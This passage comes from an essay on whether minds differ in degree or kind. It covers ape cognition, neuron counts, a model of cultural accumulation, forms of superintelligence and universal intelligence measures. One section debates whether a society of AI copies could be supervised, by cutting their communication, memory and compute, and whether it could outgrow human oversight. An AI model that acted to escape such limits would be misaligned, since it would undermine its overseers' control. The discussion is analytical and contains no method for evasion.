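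| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but the children did far better on social ones. They conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others. Children use these skills to learn language, tool use and eventually mathematics, and end up far ahead of apes on physical problems too.

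The averages depend heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social score would be about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 49, reducing the children's lead from 38 points to 20. The demonstrators were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, though Herrmann and colleagues say earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign of this.

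The choice of age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and ten-year-old children would surely have beaten them at the physical tasks. That result would fit the theory, since those children would have had years to learn from others, but it would also fit a theory in which human general intelligence takes longer to develop. Wobber (2014) compared young humans, chimpanzees and bonobos on 14 tasks to see how their development differs. Earlier studies had found that abilities that appear in the first few months of life are much more alike across these species than those that appear later.

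Herrmann and colleagues also consider another explanation, that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The children did better than the apes at physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as finding a reward from the noise it made. This explanation would be close to what Penn and colleagues propose. Whichever explanation is right, the toddlers did better than the chimpanzees at some tasks and worse at others.

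### Ayumu's memory and the value of practice

The best-known example of an ape beating people at a mental task is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. In a 2007 study, five numerals flashed on a screen and then turned into white squares, which he had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Science News' *Chimp Champ* reports that when the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and human students both got about 80 per cent right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eye to scan the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80.

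Ayumu's advantage over the students seems to have come from practice, not from a kind of memory that people have lost or never had. He had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. Silberberg (2009) gave two people practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. Cook (2010) also trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. These samples are tiny, but two people are enough to disprove the claim that humans can't match him.

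A later study tested chimpanzees' working memory with little training, by having them search boxes for food while remembering which ones they had already tried. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best chimpanzees remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee more than seven. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children. So humans and chimpanzees seem to differ in degree in working memory, and not by very much.

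Unequal practice also affects comparisons that favour humans. An adult who takes a relational matching test has spent decades using words for "same" and "different", while an animal may be new to the idea. Practice closed the gap between the students and Ayumu, but most of Fagot and Thompson's baboons never learned to match pairs.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The strongest biological evidence for a difference in degree comes from counting neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is roughly what we should expect for a primate brain of that size. A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons, about a third as many.

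The comparison with other primates matters because the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, larger brains have larger, less densely packed neurons, so a rodent would need a brain of around 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human. Total neuron counts can also be misleading. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

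A threefold difference in neurons doesn't obviously explain why humans build telescopes and chimpanzees don't. Among people, a brain one standard deviation (about 10 per cent) larger than average goes with an IQ about 4.1 points higher. Tripling a chimpanzee's brain takes about 11.5 increases of 10 per cent (ln 3 / ln 1.1). If each were worth 4.1 points, a chimpanzee would be about 47 points below the human average of 100, with an IQ of about 53. Most people with an IQ of 53 can talk, but no chimpanzee can, so either brain size matters much more between species than among people, or something else changed as well.

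Penn and colleagues think something else changed. They cite a computer model by Holyoak and a colleague that represents roles separately from the things that fill them, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts in different roles. The model was hard to build from simulated neurons, so they doubt that evolution produced this ability by accident as brains grew. But that difficulty shows only that one way of producing the ability is hard, and evolution may have found an easier one.

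### How a small change can remove a ceiling

Language and culture could turn a modest difference between brains into an enormous difference in achievement. Chimpanzees learn some behaviours from one another, but humans can add to what they learn and pass on the result. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the previous generation's skill and discovers an amount c for itself:

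next skill = r × present skill + c

If r is below 1, skill eventually stops growing, because each generation forgets as much as it discovers. At that point the skill S satisfies S = rS + c, so the plateau is

S = c / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the plateau is 2c. Raising r to 0.9 gives 10c, and raising it to 0.99 gives 100c. At r = 1 nothing is lost, so skill grows by c in every generation and has no ceiling. Above 1, each generation improves on what it inherits in proportion to how much there is, and growth speeds up. Starting from no skill at all, the results are:

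| r | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2c | 2c | 2c |
| 0.9 | 10c | 10c | 10c |
| 0.99 | 63c | 100c | 100c |
| 1 | 100c | 1,000c | none |
| 1.01 | 170c | about 2.1 million c | none |

A species with r = 0.99 and one with r = 1.01 would be hard to tell apart at first. After a hundred generations the second has less than three times the skill of the first, but after a thousand it has about 21,000 times as much. Only the first species has a ceiling on its skill. That is a difference in kind, but Adler would call it superficial, like the difference between ice and water, because it comes from a small difference in degree.

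In this model, a species that is twice as clever might discover 2c in each generation, which would only double its plateau. Better teaching or clearer speech could raise r enough to remove the plateau. Real cultures are more complicated, since r depends on population size, writing and wars, and some skills have natural limits. But the model shows why we can't judge how much more intelligent humans are than chimpanzees by comparing what the two species have achieved.

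### Can it happen twice?

If language explains most of the gap between humans and other apes, a common argument for vastly superhuman AI becomes weaker. The argument is that humans are far more intelligent than animals, so the possible range of intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if humans were at the top. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay labelled "free speculation", suggests that humans might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, with language providing the rest of our advantage. Because a species can gain language only once, AI systems might become geniuses without necessarily being as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

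Little direct evidence supports the figure of 1.5 or shows what a human mind is like without language. In the discussion below the essay, its author mentions Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation. At 14 her mental age was between five and eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from missing language. Another commenter asks whether a monkey with perfect communication could learn calculus. If it couldn't, adding language to just any primate mind would not make it nearly human.

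The main reply to the essay accepts that language was decisive, but denies that it was the last step of its kind. Human language passes on knowledge slowly and unreliably. A great physicist can spend years teaching a student who never becomes as good, whereas an AI system could copy itself exactly, and perhaps merge with another. Humans are also likely to have a fairly primitive form of whatever gave us our advantage. Cultural change is much faster than evolution, so the first species with barely enough ability to keep its culture growing would take over the world before it had time to evolve a much better brain.

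The essay agrees that AI systems would have these advantages, but argues that their source matters. If an AI's power came mainly from many copies sharing what they know, people could stop the copies from communicating, or limit their memory and computing power, and still get useful work from each one. The opponent replies that a group of AIs that is collectively far more intelligent than any group of people would be as hard to supervise as one extremely intelligent AI. That is plausible once the group exists, but the essay suggests preventing it from forming.

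Both sides could be partly right about whether such a difference could arise again. In the illustration, a culture can lose its ceiling only once, and humans have apparently done so already. Better communication would then speed up growth without creating another such difference. But faster growth could matter just as much in practice. With r = 1.1 instead of 1.01, skill after a hundred generations would be about 138,000c instead of 170c, and a generation of AI systems could be much shorter than a human one. Whether some thoughts would still be closed to us is a separate question.

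## Could an ordinary mind become superhuman by speed, copying and memory alone?

A society of fast AI systems could get far ahead of us even if none of them had an ability that people lack. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, doubted that speed alone would make a mind much more capable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how. In an aside, he allowed that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

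Hardly anyone expects a dog to discover calculus just by thinking faster. A faster human would face a similar limit only if some insights are as far beyond us as calculus is beyond a dog, and people disagree about whether any are.

Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence in a chapter of his book, which the study guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks they can do.

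Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. A fast human mind, for instance, might use its extra centuries to design a better mind. This only works for a mind that can already do such research, which a sped-up dog could not.

### A thousand years in one

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, gives the example of a human mind copied onto a computer and run at a thousand times its normal speed. A second would feel like nearly 17 minutes to it, and it could do the thinking of a 40-year career in about 15 days.

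Most projects also involve waiting for something to happen in the outside world. Suppose that a fraction w of a project is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest is thinking. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 1,000)

| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | under 4 days |
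| 1 per cent | 91 times | 40 days |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 times | about a year |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | about 5 years |

A fast mind couldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, and it would experience the wait as five thousand years. It could use the time to plan better trials or get more out of old data, and so reduce w. Genewein and colleagues think some of the waiting is unavoidable, because nobody can simulate bodies, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment. Even AI research involves running larger and larger experiments and waiting for the results, though faster computers would shorten many of these experiments.

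The arithmetic also assumes that the mind's last century is as productive as its first. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the millionfold speed in his example, three weeks would be about 57,000 years. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, he says a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after only a few thousand years. Nobody has evidence for either figure. An operator could restore a tired digital mind from a backup, but the mind would lose everything it had learned since the backup except what it had written in its notes.

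Such a mind could also get stuck long before it got tired. The colleague who compared von Neumann with Einstein said that von Neumann solved a problem either immediately or not at all. If that was true, another thousand years would have helped him little with the problems he couldn't solve.

### Copies, memory and shared lessons

Most of the other digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list look like differences in degree. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and a digital mind could move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.

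But a large enough difference in degree might produce a difference in kind, and not always to the machine's advantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can convey only a few words a second has to compress what they know into concepts, whereas a machine that can send everything may never need to. The reply is that language models learn from human writing and seem to pick up human concepts from it, at least to some extent.

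Memory is a better candidate for a difference in kind. People can keep only about four or five chunks of information in mind at once. A notebook lets them store more, but they still have to bring the items back into their heads to compare them. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter points out that the work grows quickly with the number of items. Checking every item against every other takes about 25 comparisons for five items and 81 for nine. If a mind tries every possible order instead, the number of orders rises from 120 to 362,880.

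Suppose an insight depends on seeing how nine things fit together at once. A mind that can hold only five might never have that insight, however many notes it took. In Adler's terms this would be a superficial difference in kind, since more memory would remove it. Wolfram suggests in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that a bigger brain might hold more concepts in mind at once. But people are good at combining many ideas into one. A physicist who thinks "energy" is using a single chunk for something that took generations to work out, and nobody has shown that any insight is impossible to reach this way.

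Copying doesn't make any one mind cleverer, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, but it does allow more attempts. If one copy has a probability p of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies solves it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 independent copies will solve it. Even a billion copies would fail if each had no chance of solving it. Copies of the same mind are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their attempts won't be fully independent. Someone still has to recognise which of the 300 answers is right.

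Shared learning might matter more than the number of copies. A person who has learned Finnish can't transfer that knowledge directly to someone else, but copies of one AI system can pool the adjustments that learning makes to their networks, so each copy can benefit from what the others learn. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from, because it can be unclear which action caused which result.

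They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That seems right on their definition, which depends on whether the system outperforms large groups of experts. Other definitions give a different answer. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and remarks that you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A billion fast copies could probably hold one, but that wouldn't mean they had any thoughts Vinge would call strongly superhuman.

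### Nothing higher to be

The physicist David Deutsch thinks strong superhumanity is impossible. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries.

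Another mind might still perform some type of computation that ours can't. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that one such machine, with the right instructions, can do what any of the others can. Most computer scientists believe that this machine can carry out any computation. A patient person with enough paper can do everything it does. So if thinking is computation, a person can in principle carry out the thinking of any mind, and no mind is of a higher kind than ours.

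Deutsch's claim goes further: he thinks any person can explain anything that anyone else can. alanf, who defends Deutsch on the forum LessWrong, argues that being able to run any program isn't the same as being able to explain anything. An article from the Oxford Martin School says that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that a program without it wouldn't count as AGI. Deutsch doesn't think that having a suitable brain guarantees that this ability will be used. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) says that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of our species' history, and that their brains were not the reason.

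In one online debate about universality, a critic asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could understand any idea, given enough time, and if not, whether someone with an IQ of 80 or 90 could. If universality is all or nothing, it should begin at some level, but its defenders can't say which. It may instead come in degrees, in which case people may have only some of it and a machine could have more.

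The defenders' best option is to put the threshold below every healthy adult and attribute all other differences to speed, memory, knowledge and interest. One could test whether slower people would reach the same results given enough time. Hal Finney, a programmer whom Bostrom (1997) quotes from a mailing list, doubted that an average person would ever arrive at general relativity, no matter how long they thought about it. He proposed giving such people hard puzzles from Mensa tests with no time limit. Psychologists often give Raven's puzzles this way, and people's scores still differ widely. That counts against the idea that the less able are only slower, although an untimed test lasts an hour or so rather than a lifetime, and nobody teaches the test-takers anything during it.

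Deutsch could still be right despite the critic's question, because a threshold can exist even when nobody knows where it is. One example is the point at which a culture starts to retain more than it loses. But the question does show that defenders of his view can identify a universal mind only by pointing to people and their achievements so far.

A system is universal only for a particular purpose. With ten digits we can write every whole number, however large, and no other notation can write more of them. But we can't write a half until someone adds a sign for fractions, and a person who knew only whole numbers could think their notation was complete.

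### Truths we might be closed to

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human understanding has gaps of this sort. In his terms, a theory is cognitively closed to a mind that can't form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey can understand things that are closed to a rat, and we can understand things that are closed to a monkey. McGinn sees no reason for the series to stop with us. In 1989 he proposed that the explanation of how brains produce consciousness is closed to us. The explanation would be a natural one, but we would lack the concepts for it, as a monkey lacks the concept of an electron.

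McGinn's example is weak evidence, because people have often failed for centuries to explain something and then succeeded. But he can answer alanf, who asks what could limit our understanding if speed and memory don't. The limit could be the concepts a brain can form. Deutsch can reply that concepts are like software, and that a universal computer can load any software. But people can't erase their brains and install something else. They learn new ideas using the ones they already have, and some true theories may be impossible to reach from our present ideas.

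Deutsch can also point out that McGinn's series compares us with animals that explain nothing. Monkeys can't state the problem of the electron, whereas we can state the problem of consciousness and argue about it. This difference makes closure less likely for any question we can ask, but it has no bearing on questions that would never occur to us.

### Twenty poodles

Even if a person can carry out any computation, they may not be able to understand it. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997) illustrates this with a joke recipe for "Cani da Vinci" that starts with 20 poodles. A trainer teaches them the basic operations of a Turing machine, using coloured lights for input and a push of the paw for output. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains onto a vast computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape and carry out the instructions written on it. Because some dogs will get bored and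 make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the instructions describe the brain of a human genius, the dogs as a group perform feats of genius.

In his follow-up message, Bostrom agreed that the whole system would be superintelligent, but not the individual dogs. The same applies to a person with a pencil, who could work through every step of a superhuman mind's reasoning and understand it no better than the poodles understand Leonardo. A commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* says that in kindergarten he could have learned every operation a computer uses, but would have had no idea why he was doing any of them.

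The poodle example also exposes a weakness in the argument from computation. If the argument showed that no kind of mind is higher than a person's, it would also show that none is higher than a trained poodle's. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that people can explain things and dogs can't, which is why alanf's distinction matters.

Carrying out the steps by hand would also take far too long in practice. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), one Hex program does about 4.1 million arithmetic operations to examine a single position. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need 48 days. The program examined 64 positions for each move it made in training, so one move would take the person more than eight years. Bostrom (1998), writing to the same mailing list, accepted that humans could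 in principle do whatever a superintelligence does, but thought that in practice it might be least misleading to call the superintelligence "qualitatively superior".

### Checking, finding and understanding

Factoring 8,051 shows how much checking an answer, finding it by trial and finding it by insight can differ. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors is harder. Someone who tries each prime in turn, starting from 2, succeeds on the twenty-third attempt. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and can use the same method on other numbers.

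More time helps most with checking and blind searching. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can try a thousand times as many primes. It may also find the trick sooner, but the trick comes from seeing the number in a different way. It can also save more work than any speed-up. Sandberg (1997), replying to the message about the poodles, defined qualitative intelligence as the ability to find good solutions and quantitative intelligence as the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He thought that speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence.

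Long proofs work the same way. A computer program can check that each line follows from the lines before it, and so can a person if the lines are simple enough. This doesn't require understanding why the theorem is true or how anyone thought of the proof, so people could confirm that a superhuman AI's theorem was correct without understanding the idea behind it. Few things outside mathematics come with proofs, which is one reason to study weak supervisors.

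### Fifty thousand against one

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a team open to anyone. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined, and they chose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but it had expert help. The organisers had appointed several strong young players to recommend moves, and the most influential of them, Irina Krush, worked with other experts. The team also had a full day for each move, so the game is evidence about the effects of time and organisation as much as the effect of numbers.

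Voting by itself can make a group either better or worse. If 26 per cent of 50,000 voters favour the best move and 24 per cent favour a tempting mistake, the best move leads by 1,000 votes on average. Chance would typically shift that lead by only about 160 votes, so the crowd is almost certain to choose correctly. If the percentages are reversed, it is almost certain to choose the mistake. Adding voters reduces the effect of random errors but not of shared ones, and copies of one AI system would share many errors.

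In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group version of the general factor of intelligence by giving a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. If that is right, good organisation can make up for a large shortfall in individual ability.

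Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which members' IQs accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled data from 1,356 groups and again found a general group factor. In their analysis, the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. These results differ enough to call for caution, though Woolley's involvement doesn't make the larger analysis wrong. None of the studies tested whether a group of ordinary people can solve a problem that only an exceptional person can.

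The history of science offers a larger but much messier test. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted entries in four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He thinks extra scientists add almost nothing because the scientific community can't absorb what they produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist said the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple, while each later one was much harder. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and a list of great advances may have room for only so many per century. AI systems that share knowledge easily would avoid much of the problem if it comes from failing to absorb results, but they would face it too if the easy discoveries have already been made.

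### More search or more training

Board games allow a cleaner experiment because a researcher can weaken a program by a known amount and then give it more time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Its neural network judges positions and suggests moves, and the program searches ahead through possible continuations. Jones trained Hex programs with different amounts of computing power and varied how much they searched during play.

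Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training added about the same number of rating points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones suggests a simple model in which each program has a number of strategies proportional to its computing power, and the program with the best strategy wins. A program with twice its opponent's computing power has two thirds of all the strategies, so it has the best one and wins two thirds of the time.

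Search could replace training at a steady rate. For every tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search, until there was almost no search left to cut. A program with a thousandth of the training would therefore need roughly 3,400 times (15³) as much search to keep up. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet.

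So in Hex, a weak player with enough time can match a strong one. But Hex has very simple rules, and Jones warns that the smooth pattern could be peculiar to it. The weak programs also had a sound search method from the start, which Vinge's dog lacks. Genewein and colleagues point out that just adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, and even in chess. Chess programs improved because people found better ways to choose which moves to examine.

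Language models can use extra time by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Early in 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with a model called s1. Whenever the model was about to finish, they added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. On a contest of 30 hard mathematics problems, this raised the number it solved from 15 to 17. The gains then levelled off, and the model could fall into repetitive loops if the researchers kept preventing it from stopping.

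Voting among many attempts helped more. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its R1-Zero model scored 71 per cent on the same contest with one attempt per problem, and 86.7 per cent when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was taken as final. But as with the crowd that played Kasparov, voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that more thinking time can extend a model's abilities to some degree without a larger model. They leave open whether many copies of one model can achieve more together than by dividing up the work. Current models also still have trouble learning continuously from experience, because their networks usually stay fixed after training. However long such a model spent thinking, it would retain only its notes.

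## Can all minds be ranked on a single line?

Hex programs have ratings because they all play the same game, so researchers can measure how much extra search makes up for less training. No such rating covers minds that do many different things. Yudkowsky assumes one anyway in his diagram, as do people who forecast an "intelligence explosion". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity that could be plotted on a graph. A ranking wouldn't be enough, because the same ranks would fit linear and explosive growth equally well.

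### No ladder

Kelly denies that minds can be ranked at all. His 2017 essay in The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compares the line of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. He prefers a chart in which life starts at the centre of a disc and every living species sits on the rim, because all of them have been evolving for the same three billion years. He also asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any particular order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human ability, though it is less intelligent in other ways.

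The disc shows that no living species is more evolved than another, but equally evolved species can differ in ability. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as gorillas and are still less able. The list of animals is better evidence against a single ranking, but it shows only that we can't rank some pairs. We may not know whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot and still be confident that both are more intelligent than a clam.

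Kelly's other main argument is that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so he expects a mind that does everything to do each thing worse than a specialist. Different machines can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI, which he thinks will produce "extra-human" minds, as different from ours as a propeller plane is from a bird.

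But improving one ability requires sacrificing another only when total resources are fixed. Suppose a person has 9 units of brainpower and divides them 5, 2 and 2 among three abilities. A machine with 30 units could put 10 into each. Another machine with all 30 units in one ability would beat it there, as Kelly says, but the general machine would still beat the person at all three. So his argument gives us reason to expect general machines to lose to specialised machines, but not to people.

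Kelly also thinks that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, and asks why humans couldn't already have reached it. We haven't in arithmetic or memory, where he himself says that calculators and search engines are far ahead of us. But his question is a fair one for other dimensions, such as scientific insight.

### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the case more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and count it as more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each one matters, score the system on all of them and combine the scores. The rule for combining them might be complicated, for instance by keeping the total low for any system that fails badly at an important task, however well it does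 elsewhere.

They argue that nothing settles these choices. One researcher's Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Using the tasks that people care about doesn't solve this. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, dodge a softball while hovering or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We also achieve very little at the bottom of the sea. It also isn't obvious whether recognising objects in a cluttered room belongs in the same total as solving word puzzles, but if we leave vision out, we ignore a huge part of what people's brains do.

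Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that people have separate abilities rather than a general one. This is the weakest part of their case, because it is hard to reconcile with the general factor in people's test scores. But their case doesn't depend on Gardner's theory, since that factor describes only humans.

### Familiar and strange minds

The two philosophers suggest asking how much a mind resembles ours instead of how high it is on the line. They call a mind that thinks like us a familiar intelligence. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through similar mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, measures only outward familiarity. Familiarity comes in degrees. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but octopuses,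 like us, still have to move a body around and find food.

AI has no evolutionary history or biological brain, and its makers choose its goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect it to be a strange intelligence with uneven abilities. Even within one area, it may combine insight with mistakes that few humans would make.

Schneider's "savant systems" are an example. These are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which deal with a wide range of subjects and surpass us in several ways, but struggled with things as basic as counting. To make such a system match an ordinary person exactly, its developers would have to fix its weaknesses and "dumb down" its strengths, and nobody has much reason to weaken its strengths. Schneider concludes that anyone waiting for an AI that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is coming could be caught off guard.

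Someone who thinks all minds can be ranked on a single line could accept all this. Climbers who take different routes to the top of a mountain all pass three quarters of its height, and an AI system could likewise pass the overall human level without ever resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this comparison assumes intelligence has a definite height, as a mountain does. If it doesn't, there may be no answer to when AI reached human level, even for someone who knows everything each system could do.

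They apply the same idea to adversarial images. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong. It might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, for example. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a fake that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints. If all minds could be ranked on a single line, one mistake this silly might well place the program far below us.

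Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the 2019 explanation from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments showed that the networks respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. On this account, altering the picture changes some of those features. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody takes an optical illusion as proof that people lack general intelligence.

This is a good reply to the claim that one bizarre mistake shows a system is stupid, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to use the system. People can check a visual illusion with a ruler, but a user who can't see the features a network responds to will find it hard to predict when it will go wrong.

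### A score for any agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) give almost the same definition of intelligence as Chilson and Schwitzgebel: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Legg and Hutter think they can weight the environments in a principled way, which lets them assign a single number to any agent, whether it is a person, a program or a fly.

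In their framework an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter count every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward can't exceed 1. An agent's score is then

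intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum is over all the environments, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The same idea applies to any string of symbols. A trillion zeros have a low K, because a short program can print them in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

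Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 13-bit description has an eighth of that. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58, which would be a wrong answer on a test.

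The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that tries actions and remembers which ones led to reward scores higher because it makes some progress in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, assigns higher probability to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

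No computer can run AIXI, and no program can work out K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The closest test Legg and Hutter could find was José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which uses a version of K that also counts running time. One of its questions gives the letters a, a, z, c, y, e, x and asks for the next. The answer is g, because the letters alternate between two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping forwards (a, c, e, g). People have taken this test with reasonable results, but it only tests how well they continue patterns. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score on the full measure. They suspect that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and wonder whether people would do that well compared with some learning algorithms.

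*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to support the idea of a continuum, though they say this use is "not literal". They place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI at increasing heights on the continuum, and nobody needs to fix the exact thresholds to discuss how AI might get from one to the next.

A continuum of this sort allows for jagged profiles, because the score is an average and can rise while a system remains worse than people at some tasks. Even AIXI, which has the best average, doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and a more specialised program may beat it on any particular set of tests.

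Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the list to tasks of current and future human interest. But a strict limit would remove many of the guarantees that make AIXI the natural endpoint. Someone would also have to decide which tasks interest humans, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could then repeat their objection.

Others reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to weight them. Legg and Hutter can't simply drop it, though. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, if every possible problem counted equally, an agent's failures on some would cancel out its successes on others, and all agents would tie. They correctly answer that their measure doesn't count problems equally,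 but this makes the ranking depend entirely on the weights.

### Whose shortest program?

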